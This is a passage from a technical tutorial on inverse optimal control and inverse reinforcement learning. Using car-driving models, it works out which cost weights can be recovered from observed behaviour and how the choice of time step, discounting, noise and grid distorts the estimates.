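$$x^2 + 2q_{12}xv + 2v^2 + u^2 = (u+x+2v)^2 - \frac{d}{dt}\Big[(2-q_{12})x^2 + 2xv + 2v^2\Big],$$

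as expanding the right-hand side confirms. On a drive that ends at rest on the target, the bracket contributes only its starting value, so the cheapest driving is $u = -x-2v$ for every $q_{12}$. The cost is never negative as long as $q_{12}^2 \le q_1q_2 = 2$. Every value from $-\sqrt2$ to $\sqrt2$ therefore gives an acceptable cost and the same driving. At $q_{12} = 1.4$ the driver dislikes moving away from the target and enjoys approaching it. At $-1.4$ the driver has the opposite tastes, and no recording of this car can tell the two apart.

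Well outside the range, the argument can fail because the driver may do better by never reaching the target. If $q_{12} = -1.6$ and the car's distance from the target grows as $e^{t/2}$, then $v = x/2$ and $u = x/4$. The cost per second is $(1 - 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.0625)\,x^2 = -0.0375x^2$, so driving away forever would earn an unlimited reward.

The formulas also show why gains should not be read as preferences. The car-following driver of the first section had gains of 0.1 and 0.447, and since $0.447^2 - 2\times0.1 = 0$, this driver puts no weight on closing speed. With $q_2 = 0$, a cost that is never negative must also have $q_{12} = 0$, so here the gains determine the whole cost up to scale. A small measurement error changes this result. If the observer measures the second gain as 0.46, then $q_2/r$ is 0.012 and $q_{12}/r$ can be anything between $-0.011$ and $0.011$, a range about twice as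 wide as $q_1/r$. If the measurement is 0.44, the weight on $v^2$ comes out negative. Real drivers who overshoot can also produce a negative weight. A driver who starts with no speed error and passes the target by more than about 4% of the initial distance has $k_2^2 < 2k_1$, and no cost of this form with nonnegative weights explains such driving.

How much should the observer worry about $q_{12}$? For prediction, not much. A heavier car, a headwind or a hill changes how $v$ responds to the pedals, but $v$ remains the rate of change of $x$, so the term still adds up to a constant. This holds only without discounting, though. With a discount rate $\beta$, integration by parts gives

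$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\beta t}\,2xv\,dt = \beta\int_0^\infty e^{-\beta t}x^2\,dt - x(0)^2 ,$$

so the cross term acts like an extra weight $\beta q_{12}$ on position error. At $\beta = 0.1$ per second, a driver with $q_1 = 1$ and $q_{12} = 1$ drives like one with $q_1 = 1.1$ and no cross term. The observer then recovers only the sum $q_1 + \beta q_{12}$.

### Counting the free directions

Adding a multiple of $2xv$ is a case of potential shaping, and the same idea gives the count for any linear system. Let $x$ now stand for the whole state, with $n$ components, and let there be $m$ controls with independent effects. Take a potential $x^\top S x$ with $S$ symmetric. Along a drive it changes at the rate

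$$\frac{d}{dt}\,x^\top S x = x^\top(A^\top S + SA)\,x + 2x^\top SB\,u .$$

Adding this to the cost changes no behaviour, but the last term is a product of state and action, which the assumed form forbids. So $SB$ must be zero: the potential may involve only the part of the state that the controls do not push directly. For the car that part is position. In general it has $n-m$ dimensions, and a symmetric matrix on it has

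$$\frac{(n-m)(n-m+1)}{2}$$

free entries. This is the number of directions in which an observer can move the state weights without changing the gain, besides the overall scale.

No other quadratic cost with the same $R$ fits. The gain $K = R^{-1}B^\top P$ determines $B^\top P$, so if two costs share a gain, their Riccati matrices differ by some $D$ with $B^\top D = 0$. Subtracting their Riccati equations cancels the quadratic term and leaves $\Delta Q = -(A^\top D + DA)$, which is the shaping term with $S = -D$. Different choices of $S$ also give different costs if the system is controllable, meaning that the controls can steer the state anywhere. Suppose two choices give the same cost, and let $E$ be their difference. Then $A^\top E + EA = 0$ and $B^\top E = 0$, so $B^\top A^\top E = -B^\top EA = 0$. Repeating the step gives $B^\top (A^\top)^k E = 0$ for every $k$, which in a controllable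 system implies $E = 0$.

In discrete time the potential changes over one step by

$$x^\top(A^\top SA - S)\,x + 2x^\top A^\top SB\,u + u^\top B^\top SB\,u .$$

The product term vanishes when $A^\top SB = 0$. If $A$ is invertible, this means $SB = 0$, which also removes the last term, so the count is the same. The subtraction argument carries over too, since $A-BK$ is then invertible and the gain still fixes $B^\top P$. Invertibility is a mild condition because sampling a continuous linear system always produces an invertible $A$ (Zhang, Umenberger and Hu, 2018, *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*). Without it, the count can be too low. For example, if the driver sets the next state directly, $x_{t+1} = u_t$, the driver chooses zero whatever the weight on $x$, but the formula incorrectly gives no free directions.

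The lane model has $n=m=1$ and no free directions. The car with acceleration control has $n=2$, $m=1$ and one free direction. A car that moves in a plane, with separate control of its two accelerations, has $n=4$, $m=2$ and three free directions. If the observer allows products of state and action in the cost, every symmetric $S$ is admissible and the number of free directions rises to $n(n+1)/2$, which is three for the car with $n=2$.

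*Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (Li, Yao and Hu, 2018) proves the continuous-time count for drives of fixed length with a cost on the final state, assuming that $R$ is known and that the gain is known at every moment. The costs that fit are the nonnegative members of an affine family (one solution plus any combination of the free directions). If one of them puts a positive cost on every nonzero state, infinitely many others also fit. If the solution lies on the boundary of the set of nonnegative costs, as with the car-following driver above, it may be unique.

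Their two-state examples show both outcomes. The dynamics are $\dot x_1 = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $\dot x_2 = -x_2 + u$, so the free direction is the rate of change of $x_1^2$, which is $2x_1(2x_1+x_2)$. If the state cost is $(2x_1+x_2)^2$, adding $\alpha$ times the free direction gives

$$(2x_1+x_2)\big(2x_1 + x_2 + 2\alpha x_1\big),$$

a product of two different linear expressions, which is negative for some states unless $\alpha = 0$. That cost is unique. If the state cost is $2x_2^2$, Li and colleagues find that every $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 gives the same controller. This range checks only the running cost. The cost on the final state has to fall by $\alpha x_1^2$ to compensate, so if it starts with a weight of 1 on $x_1^2$, as in their first example, it turns negative beyond $\alpha = 1$. The full range applies to an infinite horizon, where there is no final state to pay for.

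*Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (Zhang and Ringh, 2023) covers drives without an end, in which the expert minimises the long-run average cost while random disturbances push the state around. With $R$ known, Zhang and Ringh prove that the gain always determines $Q$ if there are as many controls as states, and never does if there are fewer controls and $Q$ is positive definite. One of their examples is a sampled version of the car here, with a cost that penalises only position. Some costs that also penalise speed give the same gain, although in continuous time the position-only cost is unique.

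With several controls, the demonstrations may leave more than the overall scale of the cost undetermined. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, note that any candidate $R$ must make $RKB$ symmetric, but this condition rules out little when the controls affect separate parts of the motion. Suppose steering affects only sideways motion, the pedals affect only motion along the road, and no term of the cost mixes the two. The driver is then solving two unrelated problems, so multiplying every weight in the sideways problem by ten leaves the driving unchanged. The observer recovers the preferences within each problem but not how much lateness the driver would accept to avoid a sideways jolt. On a bend the problems interact, because sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed, so a driver who slows down for the bend reveals something about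 this trade-off.

### Jerk, and the case for a diagonal cost

Passengers notice sudden changes of acceleration, so a model may let the driver control jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, and put the price $r$ on that. The state is then position error $x$, speed error $v$ and acceleration $a$. With $n=3$ and $m=1$ there are three free directions. The control does not directly push $x$ or $v$, so the allowed potentials are combinations of $x^2$, $xv$ and $v^2$, and their rates of change are

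$$2xv, \qquad v^2 + xa, \qquad 2va .$$

The middle expression is more troublesome than anything in the acceleration model because it contains $v^2$, whose weight most observers want to know. Raising the weights on $v^2$ and $xa$ by the same amount does not change the optimal trajectory.

Write the cost as $q_xx^2 + q_vv^2 + q_aa^2 + c\,xa + ru^2$, leaving out $xv$ and $va$, which have no effect. For the gain in $u = -k_1x - k_2v - k_3a$, the Riccati equation gives

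$$\frac{q_x}{r} = k_1^2, \qquad \frac{q_v - c}{r} = k_2^2 - 2k_1k_3, \qquad \frac{q_a}{r} = k_3^2 - 2k_2 .$$

If the gain is $(1,3,3)$ and $r = 1$, then $q_x = 1$, $q_a = 3$ and $q_v - c = 3$. The state cost $x^2 + 3v^2 + 3a^2$ fits these values. So does $x^2 - 3xa + 3a^2$, which gives no weight to speed error but penalizes accelerating back towards the target. Both costs are positive whenever $x$ or $a$ is nonzero. Because both explain the gain equally well, an observer can't tell from it whether the driver minds speed errors.

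If the observer assumes that the cost is diagonal, meaning that it has only squared terms, all three squared weights can be recovered relative to $r$. This is because each of the three free directions contains its own product ($xv$, $xa$ or $va$), so no nonzero combination of them cancels all the products. Assuming a diagonal cost also sets $q_{12} = 0$ in the acceleration model.

This works for chains in which each state is the rate of change of the one before, but not in general. Take two quantities with $\dot x_1 = x_1 + u$ and $\dot x_2 = -x_2 + u$. The rate of change of $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ is $2(x_1^2 - x_2^2)$, which has no product term. Raising the weight on $x_1^2$ and lowering the weight on $x_2^2$ by the same amount therefore changes the total cost only by an amount that depends on the start and end states.

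Diagonality also depends on which quantities the observer chooses to square. Consider a driver who minds the present position error and, equally, the error to expect in two seconds at the present speed:

$$0.5x^2 + 0.5(x+2v)^2 = x^2 + 2xv + 2v^2 .$$

In the acceleration model, this is the gain-$(1,2)$ driver with $q_{12} = 1$. A driver who penalizes position and speed separately, with cost $x^2 + 2v^2$, behaves identically. Each cost is diagonal in its own features. In terms of $x$ and $v$, both put a weight of 1 on $x^2$ and 2 on $v^2$, and they differ only in the cross term, which cannot be recovered from the driving. Assuming a diagonal cost therefore means assuming that we already know which features the driver cares about.

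### What fixed endpoints hide

Many driving costs include a desired speed. Let $v$ now be the car's actual speed and $v_d$ the driver's desired speed, and suppose the cost per second is $q(v-v_d)^2 + ru^2$. On an open road, the observer can recover $v_d$ because it is the speed at which the driver stops accelerating.

Now suppose the observer cuts the recording into clips and asks, for each clip, which cost makes the recorded path the best way of getting from its first state to its last in the recorded time. The speed term adds up to

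$$q\int_0^T (v-v_d)^2\,dt = q\int_0^T v^2\,dt - 2qv_d\,\big[\text{distance covered}\big] + qv_d^2\,T .$$

The start, end and duration are given, so every path covers the same distance in the same time. Only the first integral depends on the path, and it does not contain $v_d$. The ratio $q/r$ still affects the path because it determines how sharply the speed profile bends.

For example, a driver enters and leaves a 200-metre stretch at 15 metres per second and takes 10 seconds over it, with $q/r = 0.04$. The optimal speed satisfies $\ddot v = 0.04\,(v - c)$, where the constant $c$ takes whatever value makes the distance come out right. Solving for a path symmetric about the midpoint gives

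$$v(t) = 35.97 - 13.59\cosh\big(0.2(t-5)\big),$$

which peaks at 22.4 metres per second. This is the best path whether the driver would like to travel at 18 metres per second or at 30.

Software may still return a desired speed, but the estimate depends on what the observer assumes the driver was free to choose. If the observer wrongly treats the distance as free, the equation for $v$ has $v_d$ in place of $c$, and the estimate is 36 metres per second. If the observer instead fixes the distance and treats the duration as free, optimal-control theory adds one condition, which here reduces to $v_d^2 = v_m(2c - v_m)$ with $v_m$ the peak speed, and the estimate is 33 metres per second. The recorded path is not evidence for one estimate over the other, so the assumption needs separate evidence, such as a timetable or a traffic light.

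Car-following similarly makes a desired speed impossible to recover, even without clips. Wanting to go 2 metres per second faster than the car ahead adds a term to the cost proportional to relative speed. This term sums to a constant, because a driver who settles at a preferred gap ends up at the same relative position whatever happens on the way. The preferred gap itself can be observed, because it is where the driver settles.

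Targets enter a quadratic cost as linear terms, and two results address when these terms can be recovered. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) treats a controller that replans at every step and carries out only the first action of each plan. If the quadratic weights are known, the unknown state targets are identifiable when a certain matrix has full column rank. That matrix has one row per control, so the behaviour of a driver with one control and two unknown targets, a gap and a speed, determines at most one combination of them. Over a fixed horizon, the gain changes with time, which provides more equations. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (2022) shows that the resulting behaviour determines both the quadratic state weights and the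 linear terms, under conditions that include a known control cost.

### When the ending or part of the cost is known

An observer who knows the cost of the final state can rule out all but one member of the family that Li and colleagues found, because every change in the running cost within that family comes with a matching change in the final cost. Zhang and colleagues prove the discrete-time version for a final cost of zero. If $R$ is known and there are at least $n+2$ time points, only one $Q$ produces the observed sequence of closed-loop dynamics.

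The extra information sits in the last moments of the drive. Let $s$ be the time remaining, and suppose the acceleration-controlled driver pays nothing for the final state. Close to the end, the Riccati equation gives

$$r\,k_1 \approx q_{12}\,s + \tfrac12 q_1 s^2 .$$

With $r=1$, $q_1 = 1$, $q_2 = 2$ and a tenth of a second to go, the gain on position error is about 0.005 if $q_{12} = 0$ and about 0.10 if $q_{12} = 1$. So the invisible cross term becomes visible, but only to an observer who knows when the driver stops caring and can measure the response in that final instant. A lane change or a parking manoeuvre might qualify. Ordinary motorway driving does not. (With a final cost that is a known multiple of the running state cost, Yu and Ni (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, can even recover unknown dynamics from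 a gain that varies enough.)

Sometimes the observer knows the price of errors and wants the price of effort. A delivery company might know what lateness costs, say, and ask how much its drivers mind hard braking. Cao, Li and colleagues show that if $Q$ and the final cost are known, the gain over the whole drive determines $R$ exactly when its rows, one for each control, are linearly independent as functions of time. The key is a rewriting of the Riccati equation,

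$$-\dot P = A^\top P + P(A - BK) + Q ,$$

in which $R$ no longer appears. The observer solves it for $P$ using the observed gain, and then reads $R$ from $RK = B^\top P$. For a single pedal the condition is only that the gain is not zero throughout, and on an endless drive the answer is just $r = q_1/k_1^2$.

They also show that knowing the final cost can be enough to determine $R$, even when $Q$ is unknown. At the last instant $P$ equals the final cost matrix, so the last value of the gain determines $R$ if that matrix is positive definite and the controls have independent effects. For example, if the car's final cost puts a weight of 2 on squared speed error and no weight on products of different errors, and the last gain on speed is 0.5, then $r = 4$.

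None of this depends much on linearity. Nakano (2021), in *Inverse stochastic optimal controls*, considers a possibly nonlinear system with random disturbances. The observer knows every part of the cost except the weight $\theta$ on squared control. At each moment, a little more control raises the control term by $2\theta u$ per unit and lowers the other terms by an amount that depends only on the known costs and the path. An optimal driver balances the two, so the observer can solve for $\theta$ wherever $u$ is not zero. Under smoothness conditions, Nakano proves that $\theta$ is unique if, at some time and with positive probability, the control is nonzero and strictly inside its allowed range. A driver who keeps the accelerator on the floor fails this condition, because the driver might want more acceleration than the car can give.

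We also can't recover $\theta$ from a driver who never uses the controls. In Nakano's counterexample, the state grows at the rate $u^2X$, and the driver's cost has one term for the final state and one for control. If the initial state is positive, any nonzero control increases both terms, so doing nothing is optimal for every positive $\theta$.

Nakano also tested the result on what is effectively the lane model with gusts, over one second, with a weight of 10 on squared offset and a true $\theta$ of 1. Each of 100 trials used 10,000 simulated drives. The estimates of $\theta$ averaged 0.9971, with a standard deviation of 0.0004. The remaining error is more than six times the standard deviation, so it is a bias, presumably because sums over time steps approximated the integrals. For practical purposes, the method recovered the weight $\theta$. But Nakano gave it every other term of the cost,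 which an observer of ordinary driving doesn't have.

### Driving features and what they require

Except where noted, the table assumes known linear dynamics, a known average response and no discounting. "Relative to effort" means as a ratio to the weight on the squared control.

| Feature of the cost | Recoverable? | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall scale of all weights | No | A noisy expert reveals it relative to the temperature |
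| Squared position or gap error | Yes, relative to effort | Acceleration or jerk control; no products of state and action |
| Squared speed error, acceleration control | Yes, relative to effort | No products of state and action |
| Position error times speed error | No | Becomes recoverable if the drive has a real end with a known final cost |
| Squared acceleration, jerk control | Yes, relative to effort | No products of state and action |
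| Squared speed error, jerk control | Only after subtracting the weight on position error times acceleration | Fully recoverable if the cost is diagonal in position, speed and acceleration |
| Weight on effort itself | Yes | All other terms known; control sometimes nonzero and not at its limit |
| Sideways comfort against progress along the road | No | Steering and pedals act separately and the cost does not mix them |
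| Preferred gap to the car ahead | Yes | The driver has time to settle |
| Desired speed on an open road | Yes | The driver is free to choose the distance covered |
| Desired speed in a clip | No | Start, end and duration fixed |
| Desired speed relative to the car ahead | No | The driver settles at a preferred gap |

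## Choosing the time step and the grid

The formulas for the car require its gain in continuous time, but a recording contains only samples, and most methods for estimating rewards require a discrete-time model. The observer therefore has to choose a time step $h$, a rule for advancing the car's state by one step, and sometimes a grid of states. Each choice can change the inferred weights, even if the recording is perfect.

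### One driver, several estimates

Take the lane model $\dot x = u$ and a driver with $q/r = 1$. This driver steers by $u = -x$, so the offset shrinks as $e^{-t}$. An observer fits a discrete LQR with $x' = x + hu$ and a cost of $h(qx^2 + ru^2)$ per step. If the cost still to come is $Px^2$, the discrete gain is $K = P/(r+hP)$ and the Riccati equation reduces to $PK = q$. Eliminating $P$ gives

$$\frac{q}{r} = \frac{K^2}{1-hK}.$$

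The estimate now depends on where the observer gets $K$. If an instrument records the control and the observer uses the recorded gain of 1 as the discrete gain, the estimate is $1/(1-h)$, which is 1.11 at $h=0.1$ and 2 at $h=0.5$. At $h=1$ no cost function fits, because a discrete driver with gain 1 would reach the centre in a single step, and any positive penalty on control would make the driver stop short.

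Suppose instead that the observer computes the control from successive positions. After one step the car is at $e^{-h}x$, so the computed gain is $(1-e^{-h})/h$. Then $1-hK = e^{-h}$, and the estimate is

$$\frac{(1-e^{-h})^2\,e^{h}}{h^2} = \left(\frac{2\sinh(h/2)}{h}\right)^2 .$$

This is 1.0008 at $h=0.1$ and still only 1.09 at $h=1$. The first error grows like $h$, the second like $h^2/12$.

The difference arises because the discrete model holds its control constant for the whole step. The model therefore requires the average speed over the step, but the instrument measures the speed at the start, when the driver is moving fastest. As a result, a more accurate speed measurement can give a worse estimate of the weight. Central differences, which use the positions one step before and one step after, estimate the instantaneous speed well. They give a gain of 1.002 at $h=0.1$, and the estimate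 rises back to 1.12.

How short the time step must be depends on the driver's gain. If the true gain is $k$ and the time step is $h$, using the recorded control inflates the estimated gain by a factor of $1/(1-hk)$. At ten samples a second, the estimate is 5% too high for the gentle driver of the first section, whose gain was 0.5, and 25% too high for a driver with a gain of 2.

Some experts really do hold their control between decisions, as a digital controller does. For such an expert $x' = x+hu$ is exact, but the cost $h(qx^2+ru^2)$ is not, because the offset changes during the step. Integrating the cost along the way gives

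$$hq\,x^2 + h^2q\,xu + \big(hr + \tfrac13h^3q\big)u^2 ,$$

which contains a product of state and action although the continuous cost has none. *Bounding Computational Complexity under Cost Function Scaling in Predictive Control* (2019) gives the corresponding integrals for any linear system. Repeating the elimination with this cost leads to

$$\frac qr = \frac{K^2}{1-hK+h^2K^2/6}.$$

An expert with a true ratio of 1 who decides once a second has a gain of 0.649. From this gain, the integrated formula returns 1 and the simpler one returns 1.2. But for the driver who steers continuously, when the observer computes the gain from positions at $h=1$, the integrated formula gives 0.92 and the simpler one gives 1.09, so the two are about equally far off. The observer has to know how the expert acts between samples, and integrating more carefully doesn't provide that information.

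### The car with a speed

In the driving example, with position error $x$ and speed error $v$, the demonstrations left one direction of the cost undetermined, the term $2xv$. This direction can change in a sampled model, but it is still the one-step change in a potential that depends only on the part of the state the control does not push directly. Zhang and Ringh write this condition as $B^\top \Delta P = 0$, where $\Delta P$ is the matrix of the potential.

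Exact sampling assumes that the driver holds the acceleration for $h$ seconds, so that $x' = x + hv + \tfrac12h^2u$ and $v' = v+hu$. The condition then allows only multiples of the potential $(x - \tfrac12hv)^2$. Since $x' - \tfrac12hv' = x + \tfrac12hv$, this potential changes over one step by

$$(x+\tfrac12hv)^2 - (x-\tfrac12hv)^2 = 2h\,xv .$$

Per second that is $2xv$, as before.

Euler steps use the old speed to move the car: $x' = x+hv$ and $v' = v+hu$. The allowed potential is $x^2$, and it changes by $(x+hv)^2 - x^2$. The undetermined term is now

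$$2xv + h\,v^2$$

per second, so it affects the speed weight. Many simulators update the speed first and move the car with the new speed, which turns the term into $2xv - hv^2$.

The driver from the last section, who minds the present position error and the error expected in two seconds, has state cost $x^2 + 2xv + 2v^2$. An observer who assumes a diagonal cost and samples exactly still finds a speed weight of 2. In a simulation with Euler steps of half a second, removing the cross term means subtracting $2xv + 0.5v^2$, which leaves $x^2 + 1.5v^2$, so the same observer finds a speed weight of 1.5. Euler steps also give $x^2$ and $(x+hv)^2$ the same gain, since the second is the squared position error one step later.

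An Euler model also distorts the weights of a driver who steers continuously. For recorded gains $k_1$ and $k_2$, and a diagonal cost, the discrete Riccati equation gives

$$\frac{q_1}{r} = \frac{k_1^2}{1-hk_2+h^2k_1}, \qquad \frac{q_2}{r} = \frac{k_2^2-2k_1-hk_1k_2}{1-hk_2+h^2k_1}.$$

For the gain $(1,2)$, whose true weights are 1 and 2, these become $1/(1-h)^2$ and $2/(1-h)$. At $h=0.1$ they are 1.23 and 2.22. At $h=0.5$ both are 4, and the observer concludes that the driver cares equally about position and speed. (To check that case, put $p_1=8$, $p_{12}=4$ and $p_2=6$ into the discrete Riccati equation with step costs $2x^2+2v^2+0.5u^2$.)

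With discounting, the undetermined term becomes $2xv - \beta x^2$, so the cross term in the last section acted like extra weight on position error. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on reward models for robot arms, derives the general result that the discrete shaping term $\gamma\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)$ is a first-order approximation to $h(\dot\Phi - \beta\Phi)$ when $\gamma = e^{-\beta h}$. Euler steps and discounting together mix all three state weights.

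### What has to change with the step

An observer who changes $h$ has to change several other numbers too. The discount factor must follow $\gamma = e^{-\beta h}$. In the lane model with discounting, the continuous Bellman equation gives $\beta p = q - p^2/r$ with $K = p/r$, so

$$\frac qr = K^2 + \beta K .$$

For the driver with $K=1$, a discount factor of 0.99 gives $\beta \approx 0.1$ and a ratio of 1.1 at ten steps a second, but $\beta \approx 1$ and a ratio of 2 at a hundred. This happens because an agent with a fixed discount factor becomes more short-sighted as the time step shrinks, as Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) describe for the forward problem in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*.

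Rewards that accrue over time must be multiplied by the time step $h$, but rewards for single events must not be. For example, a penalty for crossing a lane line counts once per crossing at any step size, while a penalty for each sample spent on the line doubles in total when $h$ halves, unless it is multiplied by $h$.

The usual discrete return also has a small timing mismatch. It discounts each reward as if it arrived at the start of the step, but in many simulated environments the reward arrives at the end, with the next state. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) shows that discounting each reward to the end of its own step approximates the continuous return better. With equal steps, this correction multiplies every reward by the same factor, so it changes no choices, and an observer loses only the scale of the reward.

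When the steps are unequal, the factors differ. De Asis and Sutton trained a simulated servo arm whose steps varied randomly around 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds, with a 1% chance of a step of about a second. After tuning, the corrected return never did worse than the uncorrected one and sometimes did significantly better. They used a steep discount factor of 0.25 per second, so the uncorrected sum gave a reward after a one-second gap almost four times too much weight relative to one after 40 milliseconds. At $\beta=0.1$ the excess is only about 10%. For recordings with dropped frames, forgetting to multiply the reward by the length of the gap causes a far larger error.

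### Action values and temperature

Let $Q_h(x,u)$ be the value of taking action $u$ for one step and then following the policy. Over a short step the action earns a reward of order $h$ and moves the state by a distance of order $h$. Tallec and colleagues prove from this that, under smoothness assumptions,

$$Q_h(x,u) = V(x) + O(h).$$

As the time step $h$ goes to zero, the action value stops depending on the action. For the lane driver with weights 1 and 4, steering 1 metre per second away from the best action lowers the action value by 0.42 at $h=0.1$, by 0.04 at $h=0.01$ and by 0.004 at $h=0.001$. The value of being a metre off centre stays near $-2$ at all three step sizes. An algorithm that learns action values to within 0.02 can therefore rank these actions at $h=0.1$ but not at $h=0.001$.

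Tallec and colleagues found that standard deep Q-learning methods, which learn action values with neural networks, break down at small steps. Their remedy is to learn $V$ and the rescaled difference $(Q_h - V)/h$ separately, because this difference still depends on the action when the step is small. For methods that adjust the policy directly, *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2021) proves that the variance of the basic gradient estimate can grow like $1/h$ in random environments. Many IRL methods solve the forward problem again for each candidate reward, so if the solver fails at a small step, a correct reward will seem to predict the driving badly.

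The temperature has to shrink along with the differences between action values. Jia and Zhou (2022), in *q-Learning in Continuous Time*, call the limit of the rescaled difference the q-function. They show that the entropy-regularised policy is proportional to $e^{q/\lambda}$ when the entropy bonus accrues per second, so in discrete time the temperature per step is $\lambda h$. The lane driver's sideways speed had a standard deviation of 0.11 metres per second at $h=0.1$ and a temperature of 0.01. At $h=0.01$, the same temperature gives 0.35, and a temperature of 0.001 gives 0.11 again. An observer who sees a standard deviation of 0.11 at $h=0.01$ and leaves the temperature at 0.01 will infer weights ten times too large.

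But no choice of temperature preserves both the scatter in the actions and the scatter in the path. If the driver draws a fresh random action at every step, the draws increasingly cancel as the steps get shorter. With the scaled temperature, and before any corrections by the driver, one second of random steering spreads the car's position by about 3.5 centimetres at $h=0.1$ and 1.1 centimetres at $h=0.01$. *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Ouyang and Zhang, 2025) proves that, in general, the motion approaches that of a system whose dynamics average over the policy as the step shrinks, which in the lane model means a path with no scatter.

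A real driver's deviations last longer than one sampling interval. Someone adjusting the radio may drift left for a second or two, and a model with independent draws at 100 samples a second treats this as a hundred or more separate choices to steer left. The observer will then be far too confident in the fit. The time step should be about as long as a deviation, or the model should use noise that persists from one step to the next.

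### Noise in the recording

Short steps also amplify measurement error. Suppose each recorded position has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The usual estimate of acceleration is

$$\frac{x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}}{h^2}.$$

The position errors enter the acceleration with coefficients 1, $-2$ and 1, whose squares add up to 6, so the noise in the acceleration is $\sqrt6\,\sigma/h^2$. Jerk uses four positions with coefficients 1, $-3$, 3 and $-1$, whose squares add up to 20, so its noise is $\sqrt{20}\,\sigma/h^3$. With $\sigma = 1$ centimetre and $h = 0.1$ seconds, the noise is 2.4 m/s² in the acceleration, as much as fairly firm braking, and 45 m/s³ in the jerk.

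*Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting, 2008) derives the acceleration formula for a widely used set of American motorway recordings, filmed from tall buildings. In the first dataset, at 15 frames a second, two thirds of all accelerations lay beyond ±3 m/s², and drivers seemed to alternate between hard braking and hard acceleration several times a second. Independent position errors of only 1.3 centimetres would, by the formula, produce that share even if no car were accelerating. Newer video data has the same problem. *Beyond Lanes* (2026), a study of traffic without lane discipline, smooths the positions before differentiating because small position errors still give implausible accelerations.

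Smoothing also introduces bias. Thiemann and colleagues average each signal over neighbouring samples with exponentially decaying weights, using time constants of 0.5 seconds for position, 1 second for speed and 4 seconds for acceleration. They differentiate before smoothing because the averaging window shrinks near the ends of a recording, and smoothing the positions first would create false speeds there. These settings suit traffic statistics but can distort an inferred gain. If a car weaves with a period of ten seconds, the filter keeps about 91% of the position signal and only about 15% of the acceleration, so the driver appears to respond several times more gently than they do. Applying the same filter to all signals avoids this, because $u = -Kx$ remains true when both sides pass through the same linear filter.

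Noise can bias the weights even when the observer never computes an acceleration. Return to the scalar driver, and suppose the observer regresses the change in recorded position on the recorded position. If an error places the car 1 centimetre too far left in one frame, it usually disappears in the next, which looks like a very quick correction. With $s^2$ for the variance of the true offset, the estimated gain is

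$$\frac{K s^2 + \sigma^2/h}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

For offsets that vary by 10 centimetres and errors of 1 centimetre, the inferred $q/r$ is 1.21 at $h=0.1$ and about 4 at $h=0.01$.

### Grids of states

Methods for finite problems need a finite set of states, so the observer may lay a grid over the road. Rounding the car's position to the nearest grid point after each step doesn't work well. With points 10 centimetres apart and $h=0.1$, any sideways speed below 0.5 metres per second moves the car less than half a cell per step, and rounding puts it back where it started.

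The standard alternative is interpolation. If the car should land 30% of the way from one grid point to the next, the model moves it to the next point with probability 0.3 and leaves it in place otherwise. This gets the average motion right but adds randomness that the real motion doesn't have. For a car that should move 3 centimetres on a 10-centimetre grid, the added standard deviation is 4.6 centimetres. *Control Theory and Experimental Design in Diffusion Processes* (2012) calls this numerical diffusion and notes that it vanishes as the grid becomes finer. Reducing the time step $h$ alone doesn't remove it. Over one second at speed $u$, with grid spacing $d$, the added variance is $d|u|\,(1 - h|u|/d)$, which grows towards $d|u|$ as $h$ shrinks.

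The randomness can distort a fit that compares predicted with recorded totals. The scalar driver starts at $x_0$ and accumulates a total squared offset of $\int x^2\,dt = x_0^2/2$. On the grid, the car moves one cell towards the centre with probability $hx/d$ at each step. Each move reduces $(x^2+dx)/2$ by $xd$, so the average reduction per step is $hx^2$, which is also what the step adds to the total. The expected total is therefore $(x_0^2 + dx_0)/2$. For a car that starts one metre from the centre on a 10-centimetre grid, this is 0.55 instead of 0.50. A driver with ratio $q/r$ moves $\sqrt{q/r}$ times as fast, which divides the total by the same factor. An observer who adjusts the ratio until the prediction matches the recording therefore gets $1.1^2 = 1.21$ instead of 1.

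Munos and Moore proved for deterministic control problems that interpolation of this kind converges to the right continuous-time values. They also compared two ways of interpolating in $n$ dimensions. Interpolating over the corners of a box uses $2^n$ values, while dividing the box into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) reduces this to $n+1$. For a six-dimensional state, that is 64 values versus 7, although the number of grid points grows exponentially with $n$ in both cases.

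A grid can also create an ambiguity that the road doesn't have. If every action moves the car exactly one cell left or right, the car alternates between even and odd cells, which creates the same ambiguity as the delivery van alternating between depot and customer. Adding an action that lets the car stay in its cell removes this ambiguity. Grids whose moves take different amounts of time cause another problem, because a reward per move is then no longer equivalent to a reward per second. In *Fast Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Interval Consistent Graph for Driving Behavior Prediction*, Shimosaka, Sato and colleagues build their graph of driving states so that the time intervals stay consistent.

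### Basis functions instead of a grid

The observer can avoid grid cells by writing functions of the state as sums of smooth waves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) does this for a state between $-1$ and 1, a finite set of actions and a reward that depends only on the state. The paper assumes that the observer knows the expert's policy exactly but doesn't know the dynamics. The observer can sample the next state from any starting state, which in practice requires a simulator.

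Take orthonormal functions $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$, such as suitably scaled sines and cosines, and write the probability density of the next state under action $a$ as

$$P_a(s'|s) = \sum_{i,j} \phi_i(s')\,Z^{(a)}_{ij}\,\phi_j(s).$$

The matrix $Z^{(a)}$ serves as a transition table. To estimate it, the algorithm draws $n$ starting states at random, samples a next state from each, averages the products $\phi_i(s')\phi_j(s)$ and multiplies by 2, the length of the interval. It keeps only the first $k$ rows and columns.

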